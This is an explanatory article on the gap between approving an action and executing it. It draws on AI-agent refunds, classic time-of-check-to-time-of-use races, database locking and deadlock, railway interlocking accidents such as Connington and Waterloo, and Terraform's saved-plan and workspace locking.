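# Locking approved conditions versus re-checking them at execution

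## The gap between approval and action

Often someone decides from the facts at hand that an action is acceptable, and a person or machine carries it out later. A railway signaller clears a route before the train arrives, a database program reads a balance before it writes a new one, and an engineer approves a change to a company's servers hours before the software makes it. The gap is the time between the approval, or the check it rests on, and the moment the action takes effect. It can last a millisecond or several days. If the facts change in that time, an action that was right when approved can be wrong when it happens.

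Engineers have two main remedies. They can lock the facts so that nobody can change them until the action is over, or let the facts change and check them again just before acting.

### A refund that has to wait

Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) illustrate most of the difficulty with a small example in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*. A shop runs an agent, a program usually built around a language model that reads, decides and acts through tools over many steps. The agent looks up an order and finds that the goods were delivered, they were defective, the order was worth 80 pounds and nobody has refunded it yet. The agent may pay refunds of up to 100 pounds, so it proposes to refund the 80 pounds and waits for a person to approve.

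Suppose a manager takes all afternoon to approve an agent's 80-pound refund, while other staff keep working. If a clerk corrects the customer's name, the refund is still right, though any letter sent with it should probably use the new spelling. If the finance department cuts the agent's limit from 100 pounds to 90, the agent can still pay the refund. If the limit drops to 50, the agent no longer has the authority to pay, and a manager who clicks "approve" at five o'clock is relying on the old limit. If a colleague picks up the same complaint and pays the customer, the agent's refund becomes a second payment for one defective order.

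The limit of 50 and the colleague's payment are invalidating changes, which happen during the gap and make the approved action wrong or unsafe. The corrected name and the limit of 90 are harmless. The usual bookkeeping does not distinguish between the two kinds. Many systems attach a version to each record, such as a counter, a timestamp or a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents), that changes whenever the record does. Every change in the refund story therefore produces a new version of something. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives a parallel case from data infrastructure, where an agent is preparing to promote a snapshot of data that has passed validation. An audit note and a failed validation would each move the snapshot from version 17 to version 18, but it would still be fit for promotion only after the audit note.

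To separate the two, somebody has to write down what the action depends on. A safety condition is an explicit, testable statement that must be true for the action to be acceptable, such as "not yet refunded" or "80 is no more than the current limit". Lyu and colleagues list five for the refund, and their prototype, with the conditions supplied by hand, handled each of the changes correctly. The conditions can concern different records. The colleague's payment appears on the order, but the limit belongs to a policy that may be stored in another system, so a program that monitors only the order will miss the cut to 50.

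An approval can stop being valid before the action is carried out, even if nobody withdraws it. In an example from Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, an insurance agent may approve claims below 5,000 dollars without senior review, and it approves one at 4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate puts the loss at 7,200. The payment is now wrong, although nobody has withdrawn the approval or removed the agent's access to the payment system. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a company approves an invoice payment and then blocks the vendor. *Approved Too Late* (2026) distinguishes between whether an action is acceptable at the time of the check and whether the approval still holds at the time of use. In *HGC* (2026), a design for organisations that switch between suppliers of agents, an approval therefore permits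 only one attempt, and the software must check authority and approval again immediately before it sends anything.

This evidence shows that the problem is real in principle, but how often it affects ordinary business is much less clear. Lyu and colleagues chose their own mix of changes and say it does not estimate how often such changes occur in practice, and Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases.

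### Time of check to time of use

Computer security has had a name for the problem for about fifty years. Abbott, Chin and colleagues (1976), in *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems*, describe a "timing window" between the moment an operating system verifies a value and the moment it uses that value. They add that people sometimes call this the "time-of-check to time-of-use" problem, so the phrase was evidently already going around. Their example runs like this:

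1. A user asks the operating system to read some data into the user's own part of the memory. The system checks the address, finds that it does belong to the user, and puts the request in a queue because the device is busy.
2. While the request waits, the user replaces the address with one that lies inside the operating system.
3. The device becomes free and the data goes to the new address. The user has now overwritten part of the operating system with instructions of the user's choosing.

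The check was correct when it was made but out of date by the time the action was carried out. The same thing happened in the refund case, except that the request waited in a manager's inbox rather than a queue, and the customer was less at fault.

Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, define the flaw as occurring when a program checks some characteristic of an object and then acts as if that characteristic still held, when it does not. They specify two conditions: there must be an interval between the check and the action, and somebody must be able to change the relevant facts during that interval. If a program checks a file and opens it a moment later, but the file is in a directory that no attacker can alter, the interval exists but nobody can exploit it.

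That split is useful well beyond files because it gives two places to intervene. Locking prevents anyone from changing the conditions during the interval, without shortening it. Re-checking shortens the interval by moving the check to just before the action, but still allows changes. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) applied the same analysis to agents, whose interval lies between one tool call and the next. They judged 56 of the 66 everyday tasks they examined to be open to the problem.

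### Two remedies, and what each takes for granted

Both remedies use vocabulary from databases, most of it from the 1970s. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that must take effect together or not at all. In *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System*, Eswaran, Gray and colleagues (1976) explain the need for transactions with a bank transfer. For an instant, the money has left one account but not reached the other, and nobody should rely on the books at that point. A conflict arises when one transaction changes data on which another depends. In their example, two records, A and B, must always be equal. One transaction adds 100 to each record and another doubles each. Either transaction alone keeps the records equal. But suppose both records start at 50 and the doubling runs after the first transaction has updated A but before it has updated B. A goes from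 50 to 150 to 300, while B goes from 50 to 100 to 200, so the records are no longer equal.

A lock is a rule, enforced by a device or a program, that stops others from changing something until its holder releases it. In the refund story, the agent would lock the order and the limit before reading them, and keep both locks until it had paid. The colleague who tried to pay would have to wait, and so would the finance department. The agent could then rely on what it had read at two o'clock, however late the manager answered. This assumes that the locks bind everyone who could change the facts. Eswaran and colleagues proved that if even one transaction touches a record without locking it first, there is a sequence of events that obeys the locking rules and still leaves the data inconsistent. The unlocked transaction changes the record after another transaction has read it but before that transaction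 has written its result. A colleague who refunds the customer through the bank's website, which is not connected to the shop's locks, causes the same problem. For agents that work across databases, documents and long pauses, Lyu and colleagues call holding one transaction open "neither practical nor sufficient".

A re-check is a new test of the approved conditions immediately before or during the action. The agent locks nothing while it waits for approval. When the approval comes, it reads the order and the limit again, and it pays only if nobody has refunded the order and the limit is still at least 80. If the test fails, the agent stops, and it may retry from the current facts. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, built a database method on this idea, in which a transaction works on private copies, checks for conflicts at the end, and either makes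 its changes public or starts over. Re-checking assumes that a program can evaluate the conditions. A program can test whether an order has been refunded, but it can't test whether the customer sounded honest unless somebody first turns that judgment into something it can evaluate. Re-checking also assumes that the action can still be stopped. If the check fails after the money has left the bank, somebody must try to get it back. A re-check still leaves a gap between the new test and the payment, so Bhadane and colleagues require that no relevant change can occur between the final check and the action. One way to ensure this is a conditional write, which the target system applies only if a stated condition holds at that instant, so that the check and the change are one step.

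### Accidents and attacks

So far everyone in the shop has done their job in good faith, and the timing was bad luck. Accidents of this sort can be large. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted many online services, and AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to an out-of-date check. Several identical programs update the internet addresses through which customers reach DynamoDB, a database service. Before applying a new plan of addresses, each program checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. One program ran into unusual delays, and while it was working through its list, a second program applied a much newer plan everywhere. The slow program then reached the main address and, relying on its old check, overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second program's clean-up routine deleted the old plan because it was many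 generations out of date, which removed every address for the service in that region.

Each update was a transaction and was sound taken alone, but the check was made outside those transactions. Normally the process finishes so quickly that the checked condition is still true when the updates are made, which is presumably why the flaw had gone unnoticed. Carlstedt (1978) observed in *Protection Errors in Operating Systems* that timing errors seldom show themselves by accident, because they need an improbable combination of events, and that when they do occur, people often blame the hardware or some obscure bug. Carlstedt added that the same obscurity makes these errors attractive to somebody who deliberately looks for them.

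An attacker who arranges the timing of a change, instead of relying on chance, can make success far more likely. Borisov, Johnson and colleagues give an example involving the file-opening flaw in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. Two other researchers, Dean and Hu, had found that a naive attacker could make a change between the check and the opening of the file in about 1 try in 1,000 on a machine with one processor and 1 in 10 on a machine with several. They proposed repeating the check until an attacker would have to win fifteen such races in a row, and put the chance of that below 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>. Borisov and colleagues then arranged the timing and beat this defence in 92, 98 and 100 out of 100 trials on three operating systems.

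A second check that still leaves a small interval before the action may be good enough against accidents, and repeating it makes them rarer still. But the odds of an accident mean very little against somebody who controls the timing, so in that case the check and the action have to become one step. At the refund desk, for example, a customer could deliberately pick a busy afternoon to send the same complaint to two members of staff. If the gap between approval and action lasts hours, exploiting it doesn't even take skill.

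### Three costs

Locking the approved conditions can make other people wait, and re-checking them at execution can result in wasted work for the agent. Doing neither can cause harm if the agent acts on outdated facts.

A lock makes other people wait. While the agent has the order locked, the colleague cannot help the customer, and while it has the limit locked, the finance department cannot lower it for any refund. If the lock covers the whole record, the clerk with the corrected name has to wait too, though that change could not have done any damage. Most of this waiting may be unnecessary. Kung and Robinson imagine a database of *n* records and two processes working at the same rate, with each transaction touching one record at random. Locking is then necessary in about one of every *n* transactions, or one in 10,000 for a database of 10,000 records.

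Re-checking puts the agent's work at risk. When a check fails, a database transaction may lose a few milliseconds, but an agent may lose everything it has read and worked out since it began, and a person may have to approve the action again. This can happen needlessly if the check fails on any new version of a record, even when only the customer's name has changed. In a busy system, the same work can fail its check repeatedly, which Kung and Robinson call starvation.

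Harm is hardest to quantify because it depends so much on whether anyone can undo the action. A shop that issues a duplicate refund can ask for the money back and will often get it. Bhadane and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a senior underwriter reviews an application to insure a commercial property and approves three departures from the insurer's guidelines. Before the insurer commits itself, an inspector reports a fourth. If the software issues the policy on the old approval anyway, a later check can find the mistake, but the insurer is already bound by the policy.

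## Railway interlocking: holding a route for a train

An interlocking is the part of a railway signalling system that ties the signals to the points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. A signal can show "proceed" only when the track beyond it is safe to use. Old interlockings do this with levers and notched steel bars, and newer ones use electrical relays or software. In all of them, a signaller approves a movement before the train makes it, and the interlocking holds the approved conditions until the train has passed. The time between approval and movement may be only a minute or two, but a train is hard to call back once it has started.

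### From request to release

*Railway Signalling Principles* (Pachl, 2021) lists the conditions for a safe route. All the points must lie the right way, and locks must hold them there for as long as the train has authority to run over them. No conflicting movement may start. Vehicles on neighbouring tracks must not be able to roll into the train's path, and every section of track the train may use must be empty. These are safety conditions like "not yet refunded", but engineers wrote them down long before anyone requested a route for a particular train.

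The signaller first requests a route. On the control panel that the Department of the Environment described in its report on Lenton in 1971, the signaller pressed one button for the route's entrance and another for its exit, and a chain of white lights marked the path. The interlocking checks the request against the routes that other trains already hold. Two routes that need the same points in opposite positions automatically exclude each other. Two trains heading towards each other on one track may need the points in the same position, so designers have to add a separate rule to keep them apart.

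Next, the motors move the points. The interlocking logic then blocks any command to move them again, and a mechanical lock holds the blades so that they cannot shift under the wheels.

Points may fail to move when commanded, so the interlocking must then confirm their position through contacts driven by the blades or by their lock. The US rules, in eCFR's *Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair* (1968), allow a signal to show a less restrictive indication than "proceed at restricted speed" only when every set of points in the route is in its proper position. The contacts must not indicate that points are closed if a gap of a quarter of an inch (about 6 mm) remains.

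Signalling systems often use a track circuit to confirm that the track is empty. The circuit sends a current through the rails to a relay. A train's axles short-circuit the rails, so the relay loses its current and the system treats the section as occupied. A broken wire has the same effect, so this kind of fault stops trains rather than making an occupied section appear empty.

The interlocking locks the points, then proves their position, and only then clears the signal. If it proved the position before locking the points, somebody could move them in between. Abbott and colleagues found this flaw in operating systems.

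When the train passes the signal, route locking takes over and prevents any points ahead of the train in its route from moving. Under the US rules, it must take effect by the time the first wheels are 13 feet past the signal. The whole route may stay locked until the train has cleared all the points and reached its destination track (whole-route release), or each part may unlock as the tail of the train leaves it (sectional release).

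A section shorter than the distance between two axles could appear empty while a carriage stands over it. For sectional release, Pachl therefore requires sections longer than the greatest distance between axles, and a sequence rule that prevents any part of the route from releasing before the part behind it.

### Cancelling a route in front of a train

A signaller who has cleared a route may later need it for a more urgent train. If no train is approaching, the signaller can return the signal to red and move the points. But if a train is close, its driver may already have seen the green signal and may be unable to stop at a red one. Changing the signal withdraws the approval immediately, but the train still travels some distance before it stops.

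Approach locking takes effect when a train comes within a specified distance of a signal that shows "proceed". If the signaller then returns that signal to red, the points stay locked, and no conflicting signal can clear, until a set time has passed. The lock can end sooner if the train passes the signal, because route locking then protects the train. The Australian Rail Track Corporation's standard, *Common Signal Design Principles* (2015), also allows the lock to end early if there is other proof that the train has stopped.

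Railways differ over when this lock should begin. ARTC starts it once the driver has sighted a signal that the cancellation would change. According to Pachl, railways that follow German practice fully lock the whole route as soon as the signal clears, wherever the train is. The US rules also permit time locking, which needs no equipment to detect an approaching train but imposes the wait on every cancellation, even when no train is near.

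ARTC's standard timer for running signals, which control ordinary train movements, is 240 seconds. It falls to 120 seconds where track circuits do not fully cover the start of braking, and to between 30 and 60 seconds for the small ground signals that control shunting. Where signals are further apart than a train's braking distance, designers must lengthen the time. The US rules let each railroad set its own interval, but it must test the timer at least once a year and keep the actual time to at least 90 per cent of the stated value. The US regulator's *Signal & Train Control Compliance Manual* adds that the locking must be effective for the highest speed allowed on each route.

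The train that needs the longest timer is not necessarily the fastest. In *Approach Distances And Times* (1950), the railway draftsman Dutton considered a main signal that drivers can see from 1,000 feet away, with a warning signal 8,000 feet before it. Suppose the signaller cancels the route just as a train passes the warning signal, so that the driver misses the change. An express at 60 mph covers the 8,000 feet in about a minute and a half, runs past the main signal and comes under route locking. A train at 10 mph can stop when the red light comes into view.

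The hardest case is a train travelling at about 20 mph, the highest speed from which it could stop within 1,000 feet under Dutton's illustrative braking figures. The train takes 233 seconds to come within sight of the signal and 67 seconds to brake. Dutton adds 15 seconds for the driver to notice a changing signal, for a total of 315 seconds. The American formula of the time allowed for travel at 30 mph from a point 1,500 feet before the warning signal. On the same layout, that gives about 216 seconds, which is more than a minute and a half too short by Dutton's reasoning.

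The railway timer starts when the signaller withdraws the approval, and it must run until the train can no longer act on it. In a computer system, by contrast, the timer on a lock that expires usually starts when the holder receives the lock.

### Why the driver's eyes cannot replace the lock

Points are locked before a train reaches them because a train needs a long distance to stop. If they were left free and the driver re-checked them just before running over them, the driver could notice a wrong setting too late to stop.

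Take a train at 160 km/h, or 44.4 metres per second, and assume that it brakes steadily at 1 metre per second squared. The stopping time is the speed divided by the deceleration, about 44 seconds. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

44.4² ÷ (2 × 1) ≈ 990 metres.

This allows the driver no time to react. To replace the lock, the driver would have to spot a gap of a few millimetres in the rails from a kilometre away. If the driver noticed the fault from 300 metres and braked at once, the train would still reach the points at about 133 km/h. Pachl notes that, except on slow lines, a train's stopping distance is generally longer than the distance the driver can see, so drivers need a warning signal before the one at which they must stop.

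The Ministry of Transport investigated a 1950 collision at Penmaenmawr in Wales, where a warning came too late. A signalman had cleared the signals for an express before a locomotive had moved out of its way, and put the last signal back to danger just before the express reached it. The driver, travelling at 60 to 70 mph, shut off steam and braked fully, but the train hit the locomotive at 45 to 50 mph, 547 yards beyond the signal. Those figures imply an average deceleration of 0.2 to 0.6 metres per second squared, including reaction time, which is lower than the 1 metre per second squared assumed above.

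The point of no return is the last moment when the result of a check can change what happens. The 160 km/h train reaches it 990 metres before the points. After that, even a more accurate check could not prevent an accident.

A payment reaches its point of no return when the money moves, and a conditional write can check the conditions at that moment. A train reaches its point of no return 990 metres before the track it needs, and the track must then stay as it was. When an action cannot be stopped after the last possible check, only a lock can protect it from later changes.

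Locking a route cannot prevent a landslide or a broken rail. Where a landslide or washout detector controls a signal, US rules require the signal to be at least a stopping distance before the hazard. If a slide happens when the train is already closer than that, neither the lock nor the signal helps.

Railways rely on the driver's eyes when the train is slow enough. "Restricted speed" in the US rules means a speed that lets the train stop within half the distance the driver can see, and never more than 20 mph. Shunting movements work similarly. Pachl notes that a shunting route may lead onto an occupied track, because the driver can stop short of whatever is there. A slower train can stop closer to a hazard, so the driver can still see the hazard in time to stop.

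### What the interlocking goes on checking

An interlocking also re-checks conditions continuously. ARTC requires detection of the points in a route before the signal clears "and continuously thereafter to maintain a clear aspect", except for some mechanically worked points. Under the US rules, a signal at the entrance to a section must show its most restrictive indication if a vehicle occupies the section, if points are out of position or if the track relay loses its current. If a condition fails after the signal has cleared, the signal returns to red, which protects any train still far enough away to stop. Cab signals, which repeat the indication inside the locomotive, can show the change to a driver who has already passed the last trackside signal, but they do not shorten the braking distance.

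Designers require more than a momentary clear reading before a lock is released, because rust or dirt on the rails can prevent a train's axles from making the short circuit used to detect it. Under the US rules, a loss of detection lasting five seconds or less must not release the route locking on newer power-operated points. ARTC wants the track circuits that lock a set of points to register as clear for at least one continuous second before the points may move. A false "clear" reading could let the points move under a train, which is worse than the delay a false "occupied" reading causes.

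As an exception, ARTC requires that electrically operated points be able to finish moving if they have already started when a train arrives on their track circuit. Presumably this is because points stuck halfway are worse than points set fully in either direction.

If the proof fails and stays failed, trains still have to move, so the signaller may tell a driver to pass a red signal. The driver then lacks the assurance about the points that a clear signal gives. The Department of Transport reported on one such case at Hither Green in London in 1976. A driver saw two signals ahead change from green to red, telephoned the signalman and was told to pass them with caution. Just after the second signal, at about 25 mph, the train took an unexpected turn at a set of points and derailed.

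British drivers in this position must now keep to 15 mph and look at the points where possible. *Passenger train derailment at Penryn, 28 January 2019*, a report by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, repeats that rule. The train had derailed on points at about 16 mph, so looking is a weak substitute for locking even at about that speed. The US rules go further when the mechanical locking is out of order and no electrical protection replaces it. Staff must temporarily lock every set of points in the route by spiking, clamping or blocking it by hand, and trains must keep to restricted speed until normal working returns.

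### What the locks cost in capacity

A train's route is unavailable to other trains for much longer than the train occupies it. The interlocking takes time to set the route, and the signals must be clear before the driver reaches the point where braking would have to begin. At full speed, the 160 km/h train reaches that point 22 seconds before the signal. The whole train must then clear the section, and the locks must release, before another train can use the route.

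The time saved by sectional release depends on the layout. In a hypothetical example, a train 200 metres long runs at a steady 40 km/h through 600 metres of points outside a station. A second train needs to cross its path at the first set of points, whose section ends 150 metres beyond the signal. With sectional release, those points are released when the first train has travelled 350 metres, which takes about 32 seconds. With whole-route release, the second train waits until the first has travelled 800 metres, which takes 72 seconds. With ten such crossings an hour, sectional release would save nearly seven minutes of waiting. It would save no time if the second train needed the last set of points instead.

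Approach locking can hold a route longer than necessary even when nobody has cancelled anything. Greaves (2005), in *Quick Release of Approach Locking*, a design proposal for the railways of New South Wales, describes this happening on busy lines where signals stand close together. When one train passes a signal and a second is already approaching it, the equipment cannot detect that the first has gone, so the route stays locked until a 120-second timer runs out. Greaves says this has "a major impact at junctions" but gives no figure for the trains lost. Railways in Britain had evidently had the same problem, since RSSB's *Approach Locking* (1988) provided for reduced release times at major stations and critical junctions.

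Greaves proposed replacing the wait with better evidence that the train has passed the signal. A train that passes a signal occupies the first track circuit beyond it, then the first and second together, then the second alone. If the interlocking detects exactly that sequence, it can release the lock at once.

An interlocking cannot readily distinguish a train from a faulty track circuit, so a fault that happened to produce the same sequence would free the points in front of an approaching train. Greaves compared three versions and took forward the one that requires an unbroken sequence. The proposal also rests on the argument that track circuits good enough to clear the signal are unlikely to fail in the next few minutes. That is reasonable over two minutes, but would be much less so over a day.

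A higher-priority route can override some locks. Pachl describes points that can protect either of two routes against stray vehicles, but only one at a time. On some railways, the higher-priority route may take this protection from the other, even after both are set. This is safe because other points or signals further away still protect the lower-priority route.

### Connington and Waterloo

Railway locking, like database locking, depends on nobody being able to bypass it. On 5 March 1967, part of an express from London to Edinburgh derailed while passing Connington South at about 75 mph (Ministry of Transport, 1969). Railway Gazette's *Derailment at Connington* (1969) attributes the derailment to a pair of points that moved under the train. The first vehicles had crossed safely, but the rear five derailed, and five passengers died. The points could have opened only through "deliberate irregular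 actions" by the signalman, who was in charge of the equipment that should have prevented this.

Early on 15 August 2017, a passenger train leaving platform 11 at London Waterloo took the wrong path at a set of points and hit a stationary engineering train at 13 mph. Nobody was hurt, but the disruption lasted until the middle of the next day. RAIB's *Report 19/2018* found that the points were in the wrong position because of uncontrolled wiring in the signalling system. RAIB's *Collision at London Waterloo* describes images from the train's camera that show a green signal and, beyond it, points 1524 in an intermediate position.

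Engineers altering the signalling to increase the station's capacity used a test desk that could simulate the position of points 1524. Modern Railways' *A temporary wire left in place was the cause of the August* accident explains that the project had given one part of these points its own detection circuit. This was safe in itself, because two detection relays still had to confirm the position before the route could be set. But the desk could no longer simulate the signal to one of those relays. Over the weekend before the accident, somebody added the temporary wiring in the relay room to get the desk working again, and it was still there when the trains ran.

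With the extra wiring in place, the interlocking detected the points as correctly set when they were not. The lock could not correct them because it only holds the points as they are. The continuous re-check could not reveal the error either, because it depended on the same false detection. According to the interim findings reported in Rail Technology Magazine's *RAIB* (2017), the signaller and the driver both received indications that the points were correct.

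A train moving at 13 mph and braking at 1 metre per second squared can stop in about 17 metres, so this was one of the rare cases in which the driver might have prevented the collision by looking at the rails. But the driver had no reason to look, because the signal was green.

RAIB's chief inspector compared Waterloo with the 1988 collision at Clapham Junction, which killed 35 people and whose immediate cause was a signalling technician's poor working practice. The rules introduced after Clapham already covered temporary wiring, and RAIB said that following them would have prevented its uncontrolled use at Waterloo (Railnews, 2018). By March 2022, the rail regulator had marked the three recommendations addressed to it as implemented, according to *RAIB Report*, a letter to the investigators (Stewart, 2022).

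## Locking records and infrastructure while a change is pending

A railway interlocking locks a few sets of points for a minute or two. A database locks far more things, usually for milliseconds, while many programs compete for them. Engineers who manage cloud servers also use locks for changes that a colleague may not approve until the next day.

### Shared and exclusive locks

Two programs can safely read the same record at the same time, so databases commonly offer two kinds of lock. A shared lock lets other transactions read the record but not change it. An exclusive lock also prevents other transactions from taking a shared lock. In the refund example, the agent needs only a shared lock on the refund limit, because it never changes the limit. Ten agents can hold that lock at once, and only the finance department has to wait to change the limit. The agent needs an exclusive lock on the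 order because it will mark the order as refunded.

Google Cloud's *Transactions overview* describes how Spanner, a database that spreads its records over many servers, uses both shared and exclusive locks by default. A transaction takes shared locks as it reads. When it is ready to commit (make its changes permanent), Spanner blocks new shared locks on the data it will change, waits for other transactions to release their existing ones, and then grants the transaction an exclusive lock. Spanner locks individual columns within a row, so a clerk could correct the customer's name while the agent held a lock on the refund status in the same row.

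Locks do not help if a transaction releases them too early. Take the earlier pair of records, A and B, which start at 50 and must stay equal. Suppose the transaction that adds 100 to each locks A, raises it to 150 and releases it before locking B. The doubling transaction can then lock both records, double A to 300 and B to 100, and finish. The adding transaction then locks B and raises it to 200. The records end up unequal, with A at 300 and B at 200, even though both transactions locked each record before changing it.

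Two-phase locking prevents this by requiring a transaction to acquire all its locks before it releases any. Eswaran and colleagues proved that if every transaction locks whatever it uses and follows this rule, the result is the same as if the transactions had run one after another. Their proof orders the transactions by when each first releases a lock. If transaction 2 uses a record after transaction 1, then transaction 1 must have released the record before transaction 2 could lock it. Transaction 2 was still acquiring locks then, so it had not released any, and transaction 1's first release came earlier. The same order holds for every record they share, so transaction 1 cannot come before transaction 2 on A but after it on B, as happened above.

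The rule is stricter than necessary in some cases. If the doubling transaction had changed some third record instead of B, the early release would have done no harm. But a transaction usually runs alongside others that its programmer doesn't know about. Eswaran and colleagues showed that for every transaction that breaks the rule, there is another that follows the rule and with which it can produce an inconsistent result.

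They also advise holding locks on changed records until the transaction ends. If a transaction unlocks a changed record and then fails, another transaction may already have used the new value, and the database may be unable to undo the change cleanly.

### Deadlock

Two-phase locking can cause transactions to deadlock. Suppose accounts A and B hold 100 pounds each, and one transaction moves 30 pounds from A to B while another moves 20 pounds from B to A.

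1. The 30-pound transfer locks A and reduces it to 70.
2. The 20-pound transfer locks B and reduces it to 80.
3. The 30-pound transfer asks for a lock on B and has to wait.
4. The 20-pound transfer asks for a lock on A and has to wait.

Neither transfer can finish, and neither may release the lock it has. To end this deadlock, the database undoes one of the transfers, using a log of the changes each transaction has made. If it undoes the 20-pound transfer, B goes back to 100 and is unlocked. The 30-pound transfer then adds its money to B and finishes, leaving 70 in A and 130 in B. The 20-pound transfer starts again from these balances and leaves 90 in A and 110 in B.

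Spanner can abort a younger transaction that holds a lock an older one needs, so a transaction that is repeatedly aborted eventually becomes old enough to take priority.

A deadlock can also involve a single record. Suppose two agents pick up the same complaint, read the order under shared locks and both decide to refund it. Each needs an exclusive lock to record the refund, and each waits for the other to release its shared lock. Spanner aborts one of the transactions. When it runs again, the agent sees that the order has been refunded and stops, so in this case the deadlock prevents a double payment.

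This works only if the whole refund takes place inside the database. If an agent sends money through a bank while its transaction is open, aborting the transaction does not bring the money back, and the retry may send it again. Google Cloud warns that effects outside Spanner can occur more than once, and advises against using Spanner's locks to guard outside resources. Spanner may abort a transaction for internal reasons, such as moving data between machines, and it guarantees the locks only for the attempt that succeeds.

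### Rows that do not exist yet

A transaction that locks individual rows can lock only the rows it finds. Eswaran and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank that keeps one table of accounts and another of the total assets at each location. A transaction checks that the accounts in Napa add up to Napa's recorded total. Suppose Napa has two accounts, with $300 and $200, and a recorded total of $500. The transaction locks both accounts and adds them up. Before it can lock the total, another transaction opens a third Napa account with $100 and raises the total to $600. The first transaction then compares $500 with $600 and reports an error, although the books were correct both before and after the new account was added.

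They call the missing row a phantom. Moving an existing account from St. Helena to Napa would cause the same trouble.

Phantoms matter for approvals because many safety conditions require something to be absent. If the shop records each refund as a new row in a refunds table, "not yet refunded" means no row exists for this order, so the agent has no refund row to lock. While it waits for the manager, a colleague can add a refund without touching any row the agent has locked.

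A predicate lock solves this by covering every row that meets a stated condition, including rows that nobody has created yet. The agent would lock "refunds for order 1234", and the colleague's new row would have to wait. Two predicate locks conflict if they apply to the same table, at least one of them permits changes, and some possible row would meet both conditions. A lock on accounts in Napa therefore never conflicts with a lock on accounts in Sonoma, but it can conflict with a lock on accounts above 500 dollars. This is true even if no Napa account is that large today, because somebody could open one.

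To apply this rule, the database has to work out whether two conditions can overlap, and no program can do that for every possible condition. Eswaran and colleagues therefore limit the conditions to comparisons between a field and a fixed value, such as "balance below 200", combined with "and", "or" and "not". A transaction with a more complicated condition has to lock a broader one that includes it, which is safe but makes more people wait. The broadest condition is always true and locks the whole table.

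Spanner's default mode also protects against phantoms. If a transaction finds a range of rows empty, Spanner guarantees that the range is still empty when the transaction commits. Programmers can use an index to narrow the range that a transaction searches, so it locks fewer rows.

### How long a database will wait

With a predicate lock on the refunds and a shared lock on the limit, the agent could in theory wait safely until the manager answered. But production databases let a transaction stay open only for a short time. The figures below come from Google Cloud's *Interface TransactionContext* for Spanner, Google Cloud's *Quotas and limits* for Firestore, MongoDB for its own database and AWS's *Cluster quotas and database limits in Amazon Aurora DSQL* (2026). The last column compares each limit with an approval that takes 16 hours, from 5 p.m. to 9 a.m. the next day.

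| Database | Limit on an open transaction | 16 hours divided by the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spanner | May abort after 10 seconds without a read or query | 5,760 |
| Firestore | 270 seconds in total, 60 seconds idle | 213 for the total, 960 for the idle limit |
| MongoDB | Under 1 minute by default, adjustable | 960 |
| Aurora DSQL | 5 minutes, not adjustable | 192 |

Spanner's limit applies only to idle transactions, so a program could keep one open by sending a query every few seconds. It would need more than 5,760 queries to keep it open overnight, and a single abort would lose all the locks. Google Cloud recommends keeping transactions short because locks held for a long time lead to deadlocks and aborts.

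An operator can raise MongoDB's limit, but a long transaction can cause problems besides making others wait. MongoDB's *Performance Best Practices* explains that a transaction reads from a fixed snapshot of the data, and the database must keep all later writes in its cache until that transaction ends. A transaction left open overnight could therefore slow the server down even if nobody else wanted its records.

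Aurora DSQL would end an overnight transaction after five minutes, even though the transaction wouldn't block anyone. According to AWS's *Concurrency control in Aurora DSQL*, the database takes no locks and checks for conflicts when a transaction commits.

An approval that may take until morning therefore has to happen outside any database transaction. A lock can still stay in place during the wait if a program stores it as a lasting record and other programs check for that record before they act. Tools for managing cloud infrastructure do this.

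### Terraform's lock and its saved plans

HashiCorp's Terraform creates and changes cloud resources such as servers and networks. Engineers describe the resources they want in text files, and Terraform keeps a record, called the state, of the resources it manages. The `plan` command works out which changes are needed. By default, it first updates Terraform's information about the real resources. The `apply` command makes the changes. A team can review the plan before running `apply`, which leaves a gap between planning the changes and making them.

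Terraform locks the state during any operation that could write to it, so that two people cannot update the record at once. According to HashiCorp's *State Locking*, this happens automatically if the storage system holding the state supports locking, but not all systems do. If Terraform cannot get the lock, it stops. An engineer can turn locking off with an option, though HashiCorp advises against it.

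Terraform holds the state lock only while a command is running. If an engineer saves a plan one evening and applies it the next morning, colleagues can apply other changes in the meantime.

Terraform deals with those changes by re-checking. According to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, Terraform stores the state's serial number and "lineage" in the saved plan. The serial number rises with each new version of the state, while the lineage is an identifier that stays the same throughout one series of versions. When the engineer runs `apply`, Terraform fetches the latest state and rejects the plan unless both values match.

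Suppose Terraform uses version 41 of the state to make a plan that adds a disk to a database server. Overnight, a colleague uses Terraform to rename a test server, which creates version 42. The disk plan is still good, but Terraform rejects it because the state version has changed. The engineer has to make a new plan, and somebody may have to review it again. This is annoying but safe, at least for changes that Terraform has recorded.

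### Holding a workspace while a person decides

HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service for teams, divides infrastructure into workspaces, each with its own files, settings and state. According to HashiCorp's *Remote operations*, a run in progress locks its workspace, and later runs join a queue. HCP Terraform does not even plan the queued runs, because the current run might change what they would do.

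By default, a run pauses after planning until an authorised person confirms or discards it. If the reviewer has already gone home, the workspace stays locked overnight. Three more runs started that evening would still be waiting to start planning in the morning, even if they concerned different servers in the workspace.

When someone starts a run, HCP Terraform also ties it to one version of the files and one set of variable values. It protects these approved inputs by keeping a copy of them, so colleagues can go on editing the files without waiting. Their edits affect only later runs.

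Teams that find the queue too slow can use saved plans instead. According to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*, these runs can plan without waiting for the queue or blocking it. The workspace must be free when somebody applies the plan, and applying it locks the workspace as usual. If another run changes the state first, HCP Terraform discards the saved plan. Three engineers could therefore plan at the same time, but once one of them had applied a change, the other two would have to plan again.

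HCP Terraform may also discard a saved plan that nobody confirms within a few weeks. Spacelift, a competing service, discards a plan that goes seven days without a review or any other change.

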